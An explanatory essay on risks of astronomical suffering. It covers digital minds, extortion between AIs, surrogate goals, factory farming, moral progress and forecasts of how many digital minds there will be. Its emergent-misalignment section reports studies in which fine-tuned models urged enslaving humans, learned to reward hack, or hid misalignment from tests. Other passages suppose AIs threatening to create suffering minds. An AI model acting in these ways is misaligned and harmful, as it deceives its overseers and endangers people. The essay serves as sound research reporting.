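Owners of digital minds might also have little reason to check whether they suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* compares the future use of digital minds to slavery, which caused suffering mostly because slaveholders gave their victims no moral consideration, and only partly through deliberate punishment. If the law treated a digital mind as property, an outsider would need the owner's permission even to examine it. According to the guide, it is unclear whether capable minds that suffer little or not at all would be easy to design. If so, this kind of s-risk is unlikely, because even weak moral concern would be enough to prevent it.

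People can also protect minds that cannot protect themselves. Forethought expects that if improving the lives of digital minds is cheap, the minority who care about them could pay everyone else to do it. Sotala and Gloor cite a similar argument from the writer Ben West, who thinks people are generally "not evil, just lazy". On this view, people are cruel when it is convenient, so better technology could end cruelty by making kindness more efficient. West acknowledges that efficiency could also lead to new kinds of suffering, such as games populated by sentient characters. And if people are known to pay to prevent suffering, others can profit by threatening to cause it.

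### Malice

Some agential s-risks come from people who want others to suffer. Baumann lists sadism, hatred of other groups, and the desire for revenge as motives. Sadism is fairly rare, but many people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence requires. That belief may be more dangerous than sadism, since a ruler who holds it can inflict terrible punishments with a clear conscience. Sotala and Gloor suggest that advanced technology could let captors keep prisoners alive indefinitely in order to torture them.

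How much harm malicious people could do depends on how power is distributed. In one of Sotala and Gloor's scenarios, the creators of the first superintelligence instruct it to give every living human a planet or galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. If 20 billion galaxies are affectable, as Forethought estimates, 8 billion people would get two and a half each. If one person in a million used theirs for torture, 20,000 galaxies would be used this way. This would be suffering on a cosmic scale, but it would take up only a millionth of all resources. If everyone else used their share well, the future would be bad on the whole only if the suffering in one of these galaxies outweighed the good in about a million others.

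The chance that a single ruler of everything would be a torturer is much lower than the chance that at least one of 8 billion owners would be, but a single ruler could devote every galaxy to torture. Rulers are also not a random sample of humanity. The *Beginner's guide* cites evidence that sadism tends to occur together with narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others), so people who want others to suffer may also be unusually eager for power and good at getting it.

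The guide describes several ways an AI could acquire similar motives. Training might reward spite, or the AI might imitate the vengefulness in human writing. An attempt to give it human values might also narrowly fail and leave it pursuing the opposite of what its designers intended. The Center on Long-Term Risk now studies how spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness emerge in language models, partly by building on experiments in emergent misalignment.

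### Threats that neither side wants carried out

Conflict can cause terrible harm even if nobody involved is malicious. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button, and pressing it would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless Bob pays her $1,000.

| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
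|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

Alice and Bob both do worst if Alice presses the button. Once Bob has refused, pressing it costs her $500 and gains her nothing. But her threat works only if Bob believes she would press it, so she has a reason to commit herself in advance, for example by handing the button to a machine that will press it if he refuses.

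Suppose she does, and thinks there is an even chance that Bob will pay. On average she gains half of $1,000 minus half of $500, or $250, so the threat looks worthwhile. It is worthwhile whenever the chance of payment is above one in three. Judging by the money alone, Bob should pay if he thinks the chance that she will press the button is above 10%. But paying may encourage others to threaten him. If it led to nine more demands of the same size, giving in would cost him $10,000, as much as the button would destroy. He therefore has a good reason to adopt a policy of never paying. If Alice has already committed herself when she learns of this policy, she presses the button and they lose $10,500 between them.

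Retaliation makes threats less attractive. If Bob is certain to retaliate by destroying $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, she can expect to profit only if the chance that he pays is above 71%. But if she carries out the threat, the total loss rises to $13,500. Deterrence can therefore make executed threats rarer but more harmful.

Mass suffering could result from one AI threatening another. Suppose one AI cares about suffering and its rival does not. The indifferent AI commits itself to creating vast numbers of suffering digital minds unless the other gives up some resources. Creating them would not otherwise serve its goals, and the threat works only because the other AI cares about suffering. The victims have no part in the dispute and may not exist until the threat is carried out.

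Great intelligence might not prevent extortion. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers agents that can read each other's source code and predict each other perfectly. Threatening a target that never gives in is pointless, but if the threatener always carries out its threats, the target does better to give in. It is not obvious which of these two agents would prevail.

Bargaining can also fail without extortion. The *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, by Anthony DiGiovanni for the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives an example in which two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of a disputed resource. If neither can check the other's commitment before making its own, their irrevocable demands may total 120%.

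Moorhouse and MacAskill think that executed threats matter even if they are rare, because on many views a small amount of bad can cancel a large amount of good. Forethought also gives a reason that doesn't depend on such views. Some bads may take far fewer resources to produce than the goods that would compensate for them, and a threatener would naturally threaten those. Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out, since people with good values may be less willing to make them and could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing.

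Moorhouse and MacAskill say that they have not studied threats in depth. There is little public writing on the subject, partly because researchers worry that spreading the ideas could make threats more likely. Extortion destroys value overall, so most agents have a reason to suppress it unless they expect to make the threats themselves. Laws and the fear of retaliation may be why it is fairly rare today. But Forethought doubts that groups with very different values would necessarily agree on a legal system that reliably prevented extortion, or that such a system would last.

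### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

Some researchers look for ways to make threats harmless when they can't prevent them. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes someone who fears death threats and decides to care even more about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, which is otherwise meaningless. An extortionist would then threaten to make the sphere. The target might still pay, but if the extortionist carries out the threat, nobody dies. People can't easily change what they care about, so the proposal is mainly for AI systems.

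The new goal must not interfere with ordinary life, which is why it concerns something that almost never occurs. It must be separate from the original goal, or an extortionist could attack both at once. The extortionist also has to believe that the target cares about it. Finally, threats involving the sphere should be about as attractive to the extortionist as threats to the target's life. If they are more attractive, there will be more extortion, and if they are less attractive, extortionists may ignore the sphere or punish the target for adopting the goal.

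Yudkowsky objected that such a surrogate goal would be unstable. Once an AI really cares about platinum spheres, the risk of threats against them gives it a reason to adopt another surrogate goal or to stop caring about the spheres. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* replies that the AI could also value keeping its new goals, though it is unclear how to build this in without preventing other, useful changes. A commenter suggested basing the surrogate goal on an event that would sometimes happen anyway and is easy to prevent, so that the AI has a reason to keep caring about it even without threats.

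Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), which studies games where players negotiate through representatives and change the instructions those representatives receive. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) studied versions that rely on promises others can see being broken, such as a promise never to use a certain weapon.

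Another example is replacing a war with a simulated one. Suppose two AIs dispute 100 units of resources, and a war would destroy half of the resources, leaving each AI with 25 units on average. If they agree to accept the result of a simulation instead, nothing is destroyed and each gets 50 on average. They don't have to agree on what division is fair. But the simulation would have to leave out conscious soldiers, or it could cause some of the suffering it was meant to avoid.

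Whether an agent would accept such an arrangement is less clear, because making conflict less destructive can encourage people to risk it. An AI that would have asked for half of the resources to avoid a real war may hold out for 90% if the worst it faces is a simulation. The Center on Long-Term Risk's work in 2026 concerns this problem, and a post listed on its *Research* page gives three reasons an agent might refuse to take part: the arrangement gives agents an incentive to demand more, agreeing or refusing can signal how aggressive an agent is, and the parties may insist on different arrangements, which leaves them with a new bargaining problem.

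In an agenda published in April 2026, DiGiovanni looks for conditions that would make participation safe. One is that an agent demands the same share whether or not the other side takes part. A stricter condition is that it demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse. An agent that asks for 60% in either case meets the first condition, but it fails the stricter one if it would have asked for only 50% had it known the other side would refuse. Researchers haven't settled whether the stricter condition is necessary.

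One encouraging result comes from a 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues, which *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* summarises. They constructed strategies that sufficiently transparent agents would plausibly each want to adopt. If all the agents adopt them, each does at least as well as under the peaceful deal it likes least. But the proof assumes that the agents commit independently, can verify what the others would have done in different circumstances, and don't expect an agent who refuses to take part to bargain harder as a result. The agenda treats all three assumptions as open to question.

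DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but thinks that early mistakes could prevent this. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, but if a war killed all the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center therefore plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements later.

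### Wildlife on other planets

Natural s-risks can arise without anyone making a decision. Most wild animals on Earth face hunger, disease and predators, and the same could be true wherever animals evolve. Baumann considers these risks less worrying than the others, because nobody has found alien life and there is little reason to expect a vast new source of natural suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk is more cautious, because the Milky Way may have billions of planets capable of supporting life, and some could have sentient animals even though we see no civilisations. Future explorers who found such animals might leave them alone because they didn't care, had other priorities, or feared making things worse.

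Humans could also spread wildlife themselves. Tomasik describes two methods, terraforming (making a planet habitable) and directed panspermia (sending out capsules of simple organisms). Sending these capsules would be much easier than sending what Pearce calls "cosmic rescue missions" to help animals that already exist on other planets. If a billion planets came to have as many animals as Earth, in similar conditions, there would be a billion times as much wild-animal suffering as now, even if software can never feel anything.

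The incentive to terraform planets is weak, however. Tomasik thinks that terraforming would take at least thousands of years, by which time digital minds that don't need habitable planets would probably exist. The people most likely to terraform anyway are those who value living nature for its own sake, and they may regard predation and disease as part of nature.

### Competition that nobody chose

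Most of the human-made causes so far involve someone's decision, but a civilisation could also end up in a future that nobody in it wanted. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls this an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi's main historical example is agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, though nobody had chosen that for humanity.

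Digital minds could evolve much faster because they would be easy to copy and modify. Selection could also favor expansion in space, where settlers who used resources for anything else would gradually lose ground to those who didn't. Modern life may make such pressures seem weaker than they are, because wealth is far above subsistence and technology changes too quickly for any one way of life to displace all the others. Assadi argues that both conditions could end.

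Competition could also drive out owners who give up 1% of output to spare digital workers from pain. If that sacrifice makes a business grow 1% more slowly each year, a rival that started at the same size and didn't make it will be about 21,000 times as large after a thousand years. Most of the economy would then be run without regard for suffering, even if most people cared about it.

Assadi identifies three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between states or other powers, or a defensive advantage so great that communities could safely ignore their rivals. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are absent, its probability is at least the chance of that happening. Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance, assuming the previous ones fail, gets a lower bound of 12.5%. Assadi concludes that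 ruling out an evolutionary future requires great confidence that at least one condition will hold. But three moderate judgments can produce that confidence, since giving each condition almost an 80% chance, on the same assumption, reduces the lower bound to about 1%.

Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be. Digital workers might evolve to take more joy in their work or to be more afraid of failing at it. They might also lose consciousness altogether, which would leave something like Bostrom's society of machines.

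Sotala and Gloor are more pessimistic. They cite Bostrom's point that anxious or unhappy minds might be the most productive. Hanson expects hard-working copied brains to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor object that this depends on what is profitable also happening to feel good. They also appeal to the "Anna Karenina principle", that success requires many things to go right while a single failure can spoil it. The principle is a good reason to expect undirected change to destroy much of what people value, but a weaker reason to expect torment, which would also require particular conditions.

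### Whether many unlikely routes add up

Althaus and Gloor argued that s-risks don't depend on any one of these routes, none of which looks probable when considered in detail. Their prediction was disjunctive, meaning that only one of many possibilities has to come true. An indifferent AI needs to find only one useful activity that involves vast suffering, and it will pursue that activity. Althaus and Gloor also cited psychological research on the "disjunction fallacy", in which people judge a set of possibilities to be less likely than one of its members.

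If ten independent routes to mass suffering each have a 5% probability, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With a hundred such routes, it is above 99%.

But the routes are not independent. Nearly all of them require digital minds that can suffer, so they would fail together if such minds are impossible. In the table, each route still has an overall probability of 5%, and the routes are assumed to be independent once it is known whether such minds are possible. For example, if there is a 50% chance that they are possible, each route has a 10% chance if they are and no chance if they aren't.

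| Probability that digital minds can suffer | At least one of ten routes | At least one of a hundred routes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 99% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

Except for the spread of biological animals and cruelty to biological victims, these routes to mass suffering all assume that non-biological minds can suffer. Their combined probability cannot exceed the probability that this assumption is true, so describing more such routes eventually adds nothing to it.

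The routes share other premises too. Civilisation has to survive, it has to become technologically mature, and no one powerful enough to prevent the suffering can care enough to do so. Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligence with the right values and no rivals could prevent almost any of these outcomes. If each of the three premises has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance that any of the routes occurs is at most 12.5%. That is far below 99% but still high for a catastrophe on this scale, so shared premises weaken the disjunction argument without refuting it. Counting routes can't settle how likely they are if all the premises hold, which is still disputed.

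The same reasoning applies to happiness. Digital minds that can suffer can presumably also be happy, and there are many ways a mature civilisation could create vast numbers of happy ones. The disjunction argument can therefore support the claim that a large future is likely to contain a great deal of suffering, but it can't show that the suffering would outweigh the happiness.

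## Evidence from animals, past societies and present AI systems

Whether a large future would contain more suffering than happiness depends partly on how the powerful treat beings that can't resist them. Writers on both sides of the dispute cite the long history of how people have treated animals and one another. More recent experiments on language models provide a different kind of evidence, about how something like malice could arise in software.

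### Factory farming

People slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, most of them chickens, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses data from the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization. The total rose by 1.85% in a year, more than twice as fast as the human population. The UN records fish by weight, so researchers estimate their number. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of farmed fish killed in 2019 at 124 billion (range 78 to 171 billion), nine times the figure for 1990.

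Sentience Institute, a research group, estimates that 31 billion land animals are alive on farms at any time, 74% of them in factory farms. Our World in Data's *how many animals are factory farmed* converts this to about 23 billion. Sentience Institute also estimates that there are between 39 and 216 billion farmed fish, virtually all in factory farms, but warns that data on fish farming are limited and that its figures for land animals rely heavily on a source with unclear methods. World Animal Protection's *Factory Farming* (2025), a campaign group's press release, gives 76 billion factory-farmed animals for 2020. This figure is higher mainly because it covers a whole year's production, and a chicken raised for meat usually lives for only a few weeks.

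Factory farms already hold nearly three times as many land animals as the million-year tyranny has victims at any one time (8 billion). The civilisation of suffering minds would have about 350 times as many victims as the farms. These comparisons weight every individual equally, and would change if a chicken's misery matters less than a person's.

Baumann (2017) attributes factory farming to economic incentives and technical feasibility, not malice, and concludes that technological capacity and indifference together are enough to cause immense suffering. Baumann thinks people might overlook suffering in digital minds, as many philosophers and scientists overlooked it in animals for thousands of years. Critics have publicly described conditions on factory farms since the 1960s, so ignorance alone can't explain why the industry has kept growing.

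Forethought makes the larger claim that the suffering animal farming causes may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing, so the world today may be no better overall than it was centuries ago. Suppose each of 8 billion people now gains one unit of welfare a year compared with the past. The 23 billion land animals in factory farms would cancel that gain if each animal's welfare were −0.35 units a year. If fish are included, the break-even figure is −0.13 on the lowest estimate of their number and −0.03 on the highest.

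Nobody has a reliable way to compare a bad year for a chicken or a carp with a good year for a person. People even disagree about whether farmed animals' lives are bad overall. The forum post *Farmed animals may have positive lives now or in a few decades?* cuts an earlier guess about the intensity of one category of pain to a tenth, and acknowledges that relatively small changes to such guesses could make the animals' estimated welfare positive. Factory farming is firm evidence that an economy can ignore suffering on a planetary scale, but these uncertainties make it much weaker evidence that progress has made the world worse overall.

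### Suffering in the wild

Industry may also have reduced wild animal suffering, because human expansion destroyed natural habitats and left fewer wild animals alive. Baumann mentions this argument but considers the effect accidental and a poor guide to future technology. The argument assumes that many wild animals have lives worse than not existing.

Natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, which often conflicts with the welfare of the animal that carries them. For example, if a fish lays a million eggs in a stable population, an average of two grow up to replace their parents, and the other 999,998 die before adulthood. If the young fish can feel, and a painful death outweighs the good in a few days of life, nearly all of them have bad lives. Selection doesn't correct this, because the deaths don't reduce the number of descendants.

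*The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Jacy, 2022) lists wild animals and farmed animals as the two largest sources of suffering today. It also counters that observers may overestimate how much of an animal's life is suffering, and that evolution also selects for some good things, including altruism and self-sacrifice, as in soldier ants. In species that produce a million young, most may die before they can feel anything, in which case their number is weak evidence of suffering.

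If wild animals' lives are bad, evolution is an actual case of an optimising process that produced immense suffering without any motive. This is relevant to worries about an AI that is indifferent to pain, but less relevant to futures that a civilisation plans, because evolution can't foresee a result and reject it. Jacy notes that the evidence matters more if selection, among animals or among competing AIs, will still shape the far future.

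### Wrongs that most people accepted

Forethought argues that since the invention of agriculture most people have lived amid a moral catastrophe. Their societies had some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishment and rigid rank by birth. These practices arose from prevailing moral beliefs rather than a shortage of resources, and often nobody, including the victims, found them obviously wrong.

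The remark about victims needs qualifying, because enslaved people fled and rebelled in many societies. A person can, however, hate being a slave without concluding that nobody should own slaves. Either way, a society's educated and well-meaning members could live beside an enormous wrong without seeing it as one, so the approval of a future society's members would be weak evidence that the society is good.

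Forethought applies the argument to the present by showing that people with very different moral views all see a catastrophe in today's world. A cosmopolitan would point to the millions of children who die each year from easily preventable diseases, an opponent of abortion to more than 70 million abortions a year, and a socialist to extreme inequality. Any one of them might be right about what is wrong, though they can't all be.

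None of this implies that the world has been worse than an empty one. Forethought says that, on these views, a permanent continuation of the present would lose much potential value but need not be worse than extinction. The history of slavery is therefore stronger evidence that a future could fall far short of the best than that it could be far worse than an empty world.

### The record of moral progress

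The same history includes the end of legal slavery. In 1800, slavery was legal across much of the world. Britain's parliament voted to end it in most of the empire in 1833, the United States abolished it in 1865, and Brazil in 1888. Animals have gained some protection too. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and the European Union banned barren battery cages for hens from 2012.

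In Jacy's summary, the wider case for optimism, which draws most on Steven Pinker, is that violence, oppression, disease and poverty have declined, especially since the Enlightenment, and that people's stated values have improved along with their behaviour. This record deserves particular weight if nobody knows exactly why progress happened, because a long trend can be a better guide than theories about its causes.

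Jacy also sets out several objections. Progress has mostly benefited a narrow range of beings. Richer people are not clearly happier, and a long-running American survey shows little change in happiness since 1972 apart from a dip during the Covid-19 pandemic. Some reforms also served the reformers' interests, for example by increasing the supply of labour, and people may have no such incentive to help other beings. Present gains may have increased future danger, through nuclear weapons and climate change. Many people in the past would have deplored the moral changes that people now call progress.

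That last objection has limited force for someone whose main concern is suffering, because a slaveholder's disapproval of abolition gives no reason to doubt that abolition spared people pain. The objection has more force against the assumption that moral change will continue in a direction people today would endorse.

The number of farmed animals has grown even as the laws protecting animals have improved. *Not inevitable, not impossible* says that for animals "the long moral arc of history has so far only bent downward". The essay attributes human moral progress to moral and political reform as much as to technology. So far, technology has expanded factory farming, and breeders have made chickens so efficient that any substitute struggles to compete on price. Technology could still end factory farming, as cars ended the labour of working horses, and Baumann thinks meat grown from cells could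 make conventional farming obsolete.

### Why both sides cite the same history

The disagreement is partly about which past victims digital minds would resemble. Enslaved people could resist, and once free they could trade and vote, but chickens can't do any of these things. Abolition is the better precedent if most future minds can protect their own interests, while factory farming is the better one if most are what Jacy calls "small, weird minds that lack political power". Optimists and pessimists can therefore agree about what happened to both people and chickens, and still disagree about what will happen to digital minds.

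They also disagree about what counts as intention. Jacy's essay lists factory farming as both unintentional and intentional. It looks unintentional because people want meat, not misery, so greater control over the world should help. But people could already end it and choose not to, so on another reading it is intentional, and greater control may change little. If meat grown from cells became as cheap and tasty as chicken and people still kept the farms, the optimistic reading would be hard to maintain. If the farms instead closed within a generation, that reading would gain much support, though only for cases where a painless substitute exists.

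A reader in 1780 could have cited thousands of years of slavery as proof that it would last forever. Factory farming is less than a century old, so it may be at a similar stage before reform. But the comparison doesn't guarantee that reform will come before some power fixes its values permanently. If reform doesn't come first, a terrible practice could continue indefinitely.

### Emergent misalignment in language models

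Animal farming and slavery are evidence of how people behave. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, provides the best-known evidence on whether software could come to behave as if it wanted to harm people. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving the finished model extra training on 6,000 coding tasks. Every answer in the training data contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

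The fine-tuned model's answers to questions unrelated to code also changed. When asked questions such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice. The team calls this spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task "emergent misalignment". On eight selected questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, against none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. A second copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm and filtered out incoherent ones.

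Three controls help to explain the result:

- Models with the same training on secure code did not become broadly misaligned.
- Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but did not show the same broad change.
- Models trained on the same insecure code, with users who openly asked for it (for a lesson, for example), did not show it either.

The last control is the most informative because the code was identical and only the apparent reason for writing it differed. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind training examples matters as well as their content. They found a similar effect after training on number sequences generated by a model that had been instructed to be evil. The training data left out those instructions but often included numbers such as 666 and 911.

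*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who observed the effect in production training too, when models learned to reward hack, or exploit flaws in how their trainers score them.

Researchers disagree about the cause of emergent misalignment. On one account, a model learns many characters from human writing, and narrow training on bad examples strengthens a malicious one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this with an experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. A set of patterns was already present in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. Blocking these patterns cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, also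 found that they could raise or lower misalignment by adjusting such patterns. But fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably produce misalignment, while artificial question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They measured how close 822 test questions were to the training data in the original model's internal representation. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more evil when questions were closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. Putting the same training content into a different format cut misalignment by about half.

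Another result counts against the idea of a single evil character. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one model on six kinds of bad data and asked each version whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI fitted it better. The versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, or on bad legal or security advice, also gave harmful answers at high rates but always chose the aligned description, so asking them about their own character would miss the problem.

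How far malice could spread depends on which explanation is right. If narrow training strengthens a whole character, one bad lesson could affect a model's behaviour in almost any situation. If Li and colleagues are right, the effect weakens as situations become less like the training data, which would make the spread easier to predict but would not prevent it.

### Malicious personas as a route to s-risks

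The Center on Long-Term Risk took part in the original experiment, and Niels Warncke, one of its lead authors, heads the Center's empirical research. The Center lists the *Nature* paper by Betley and colleagues under an agenda called "Preventing Malevolent AI". In this research, a persona is a bundle of traits that tend to occur together in a model's behaviour.

Some misaligned AIs could be far worse than others. An AI that is indifferent to humans might kill everyone and leave a universe worth about zero. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* addresses sadism, spite and punitiveness because a powerful AI with these traits could deliberately create suffering, which could be "significantly worse than destruction of all value". Training that made an AI indifferent instead of malicious would then prevent the worst outcomes, even if it failed to make the AI good.

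In 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk investigated whether training on constant-sum games, where one player's gain is another's loss, makes models spiteful in general, but it has not published the results. It also led work on inoculation prompting, in which trainers explicitly ask for the bad behaviour during training to make the model less likely to adopt it elsewhere. This applies the lesson of the insecure-code control. Anthropic found that the technique prevented misalignment from reward hacking, but *Knowingly Wrong* cites later research in which it only hid emergent misalignment from general tests, and the bad behaviour returned when prompts resembled the training data.

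None of these experiments shows that a future AI will want to cause suffering. The models produced harmful text, but saying that AI should enslave humans is very different from having a lasting plan to do it. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, and they acknowledge that their tests may not predict a model's ability to do harm in practice. The insecure-code result does show that developers can accidentally make a model broadly hostile, so malicious AI can't be dismissed on the grounds that it would require malicious programmers.

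*A case for model persona research*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes its approach as a bet that the first powerful systems will resemble today's. The bet could fail if more intense training gives an AI traits unlike any human character, or makes all sufficiently capable systems behave the same way regardless of persona. But the researchers know of nothing else they can test now that is much more likely to apply to future systems.

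### The limits of analogy

All the historical cases come from one species on one planet, and they are not independent, since the same economies and often the same beliefs produced several of them. Suppose someone starts out thinking that the share of industrial civilisations that farm sentient animals on a mass scale is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. After observing one civilisation that does, they should put the chance that the next one will at two in three. But they should still be very uncertain about the true share, with the central 95% of their probability lying between 16% and 99%.

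Writers also choose their cases because of how they turned out. Anyone estimating how often technology combined with indifference leads to mass suffering would also have to include technologies such as anaesthesia, which reduced suffering, and the tractor, which spared working animals. Nobody has compiled a list that includes such cases. The same fact can also be counted twice. Jacy warns that the decline of violence, for instance, can appear as evidence both of historical progress and of people's good intentions, and should not receive full weight under both headings.

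Digital minds have no close precedent. Slaveholders and farmers exploited beings that had already evolved the capacity for pain, whereas a designer of digital minds might be able to leave that capacity out, or make the pain worse. The nearest case is probably the modern meat chicken, which breeders reshaped for growth and efficiency, but they could only modify an existing animal. Software can also be copied in seconds, so abuse on a scale that took farming decades to reach could happen almost at once, and a reform could spread just as quickly. As Jacy observes, the more reliably people can reason about the long-term future, the less the historical record matters compared with the reasons behind it. Animals suffered in factory farms because causing suffering cost less than avoiding it and because they had no power. An estimate of how likely digital minds are to suffer in the same way has to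 start with whether both conditions would hold for them.

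## Forecasts, estimates and surveys

Researchers can't yet observe whether digital minds suffer or have any power, so they ask experts for forecasts, make rough calculations and survey the public. The resulting estimates cover how many digital minds there will be, whether the long-term future will be good on balance, and how much happiness people think it takes to outweigh suffering.

### Expert forecasts of digital minds

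In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people for probabilities and reasons about digital minds for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The participants were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people with no specific expertise. The survey defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. This definition excludes simpler minds, which one participant expected to arrive earlier and soon outnumber humans.

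| Claim | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Digital minds are possible in principle | 90% |
| Someone will create one at some point | 73% |
| The first will exist by 2030 | 20% |
| By 2040 | 40% |
| By 2050 | 50% |
| By 2100 | 65% |

These probabilities allow for the chance that a catastrophe or a ban comes first. Participants mentioned catastrophe far more often than any other obstacle, so their estimates would be higher for a world that avoids one.

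Estimates differed widely between professions. The median probability of digital minds by 2040 was about 50% among both the AI experts and the digital minds researchers, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the professional forecasters. Seven forecasters are too few for a firm conclusion, but the gap suggests that the overall median depends heavily on who was surveyed. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important. They recommend comparing it with a larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, in which the median date for a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience was 2050 among both AI researchers and members of the US public. That agreement makes it less likely that the 2050 figure merely reflects a sympathetic sample, but it doesn't show that the figure is right, because nobody has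 a reliable test for experience in a machine.

Most of the later questions asked participants to suppose that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040. If so, the median participant expected the combined welfare capacity of digital minds to match that of a thousand humans after one year, a million after two, a billion after five and a trillion after ten. A trillion humans is about 125 times the present population and an eighth of the 8 trillion minds in the opening example. The forecast covers the minds' capacity for suffering and enjoyment, not how much of either they would experience.

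One argument for such rapid growth is based on computing power. If a digital mind needs about as much computation as a human brain, roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, then a trillion of them need 10²⁷. At the time of the survey, the computing power used to train AI was growing 4.6-fold each year and algorithms were becoming three times as efficient each year, so effective capacity was growing about 14-fold annually. At that rate it increases a thousandfold in less than three years. Energy, capital, regulation or a lack of demand could slow this, and some participants expected much slower growth. Among those who did not answer "never", the average time to reach a trillion humans' capacity was almost 500 years. The assumption about 2040 also favours fast growth, because if machine learning produces a digital mind that soon, making more is presumably easy.

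Only 52 participants answered a question on whether digital minds' welfare would be positive or negative overall ten years after the first digital mind. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), the median was 5 and the mean 4.4, and 20% of respondents expected welfare to be negative overall. Optimists argued that designers could build minds to be happy, that happy minds might work and sell better, and that digital minds might be able to change their own unpleasant states. Pessimists pointed to mistreatment, a lack of legal protection, monotonous work, and training methods that might hurt.

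This 20% is the share of respondents who expected digital minds to suffer more than they enjoy, not the probability that they will. Someone who expects happiness to outweigh suffering may still think there is a 40% chance of the reverse. Multiplying the 20% by the 73% chance that digital minds will exist therefore does not show a 15% chance of a digital population that suffers more than it enjoys. The question also covered only the first decade and left each participant to decide how to weigh suffering against happiness.

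Answers to another question weaken the optimists' argument about design. The median participant expected humans to have deliberately created only 37% of the digital minds that exist after ten years, though answers clustered near 0% and 100%, so few participants held a view close to the median. If most digital minds are accidental by-products of building useful software, their makers will not have designed them to be happy, though they may be happy anyway.

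### Estimating how many there will be

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, counts AI systems that have several of five observable traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn and develop, and general intelligence. The paper avoids the question of consciousness, so a system can qualify without feeling anything. People would be most likely to treat these systems as minds, which matters for how society reacts to them whether or not they have experiences.

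Shiller estimates the number of future digital minds from both demand and supply. For demand, Shiller lists possible uses, such as virtual friends, personal secretaries, game characters and replacements for office workers, and predicts how many people or firms will adopt each. For supply, Shiller projects the total capacity of AI chips, assumes that some share of it will run digital minds, and calculates how many minds that share could support. Both methods give a range from millions to tens of billions over the coming decades. Shiller concludes that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with a 95% confidence interval spanning several orders of magnitude.

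Computing power is unlikely to be the main limit, so the median estimate depends mostly on what consumers want. If people are comfortable with AI that behaves like a person, companions and assistants will probably be the largest group. But the number of people limits the number of companions, since few people would have time for a thousand. If half of the world's 8 billion people had two each, there would be 8 billion companions. A company that runs simulations or replaces office workers with software has no such limit.

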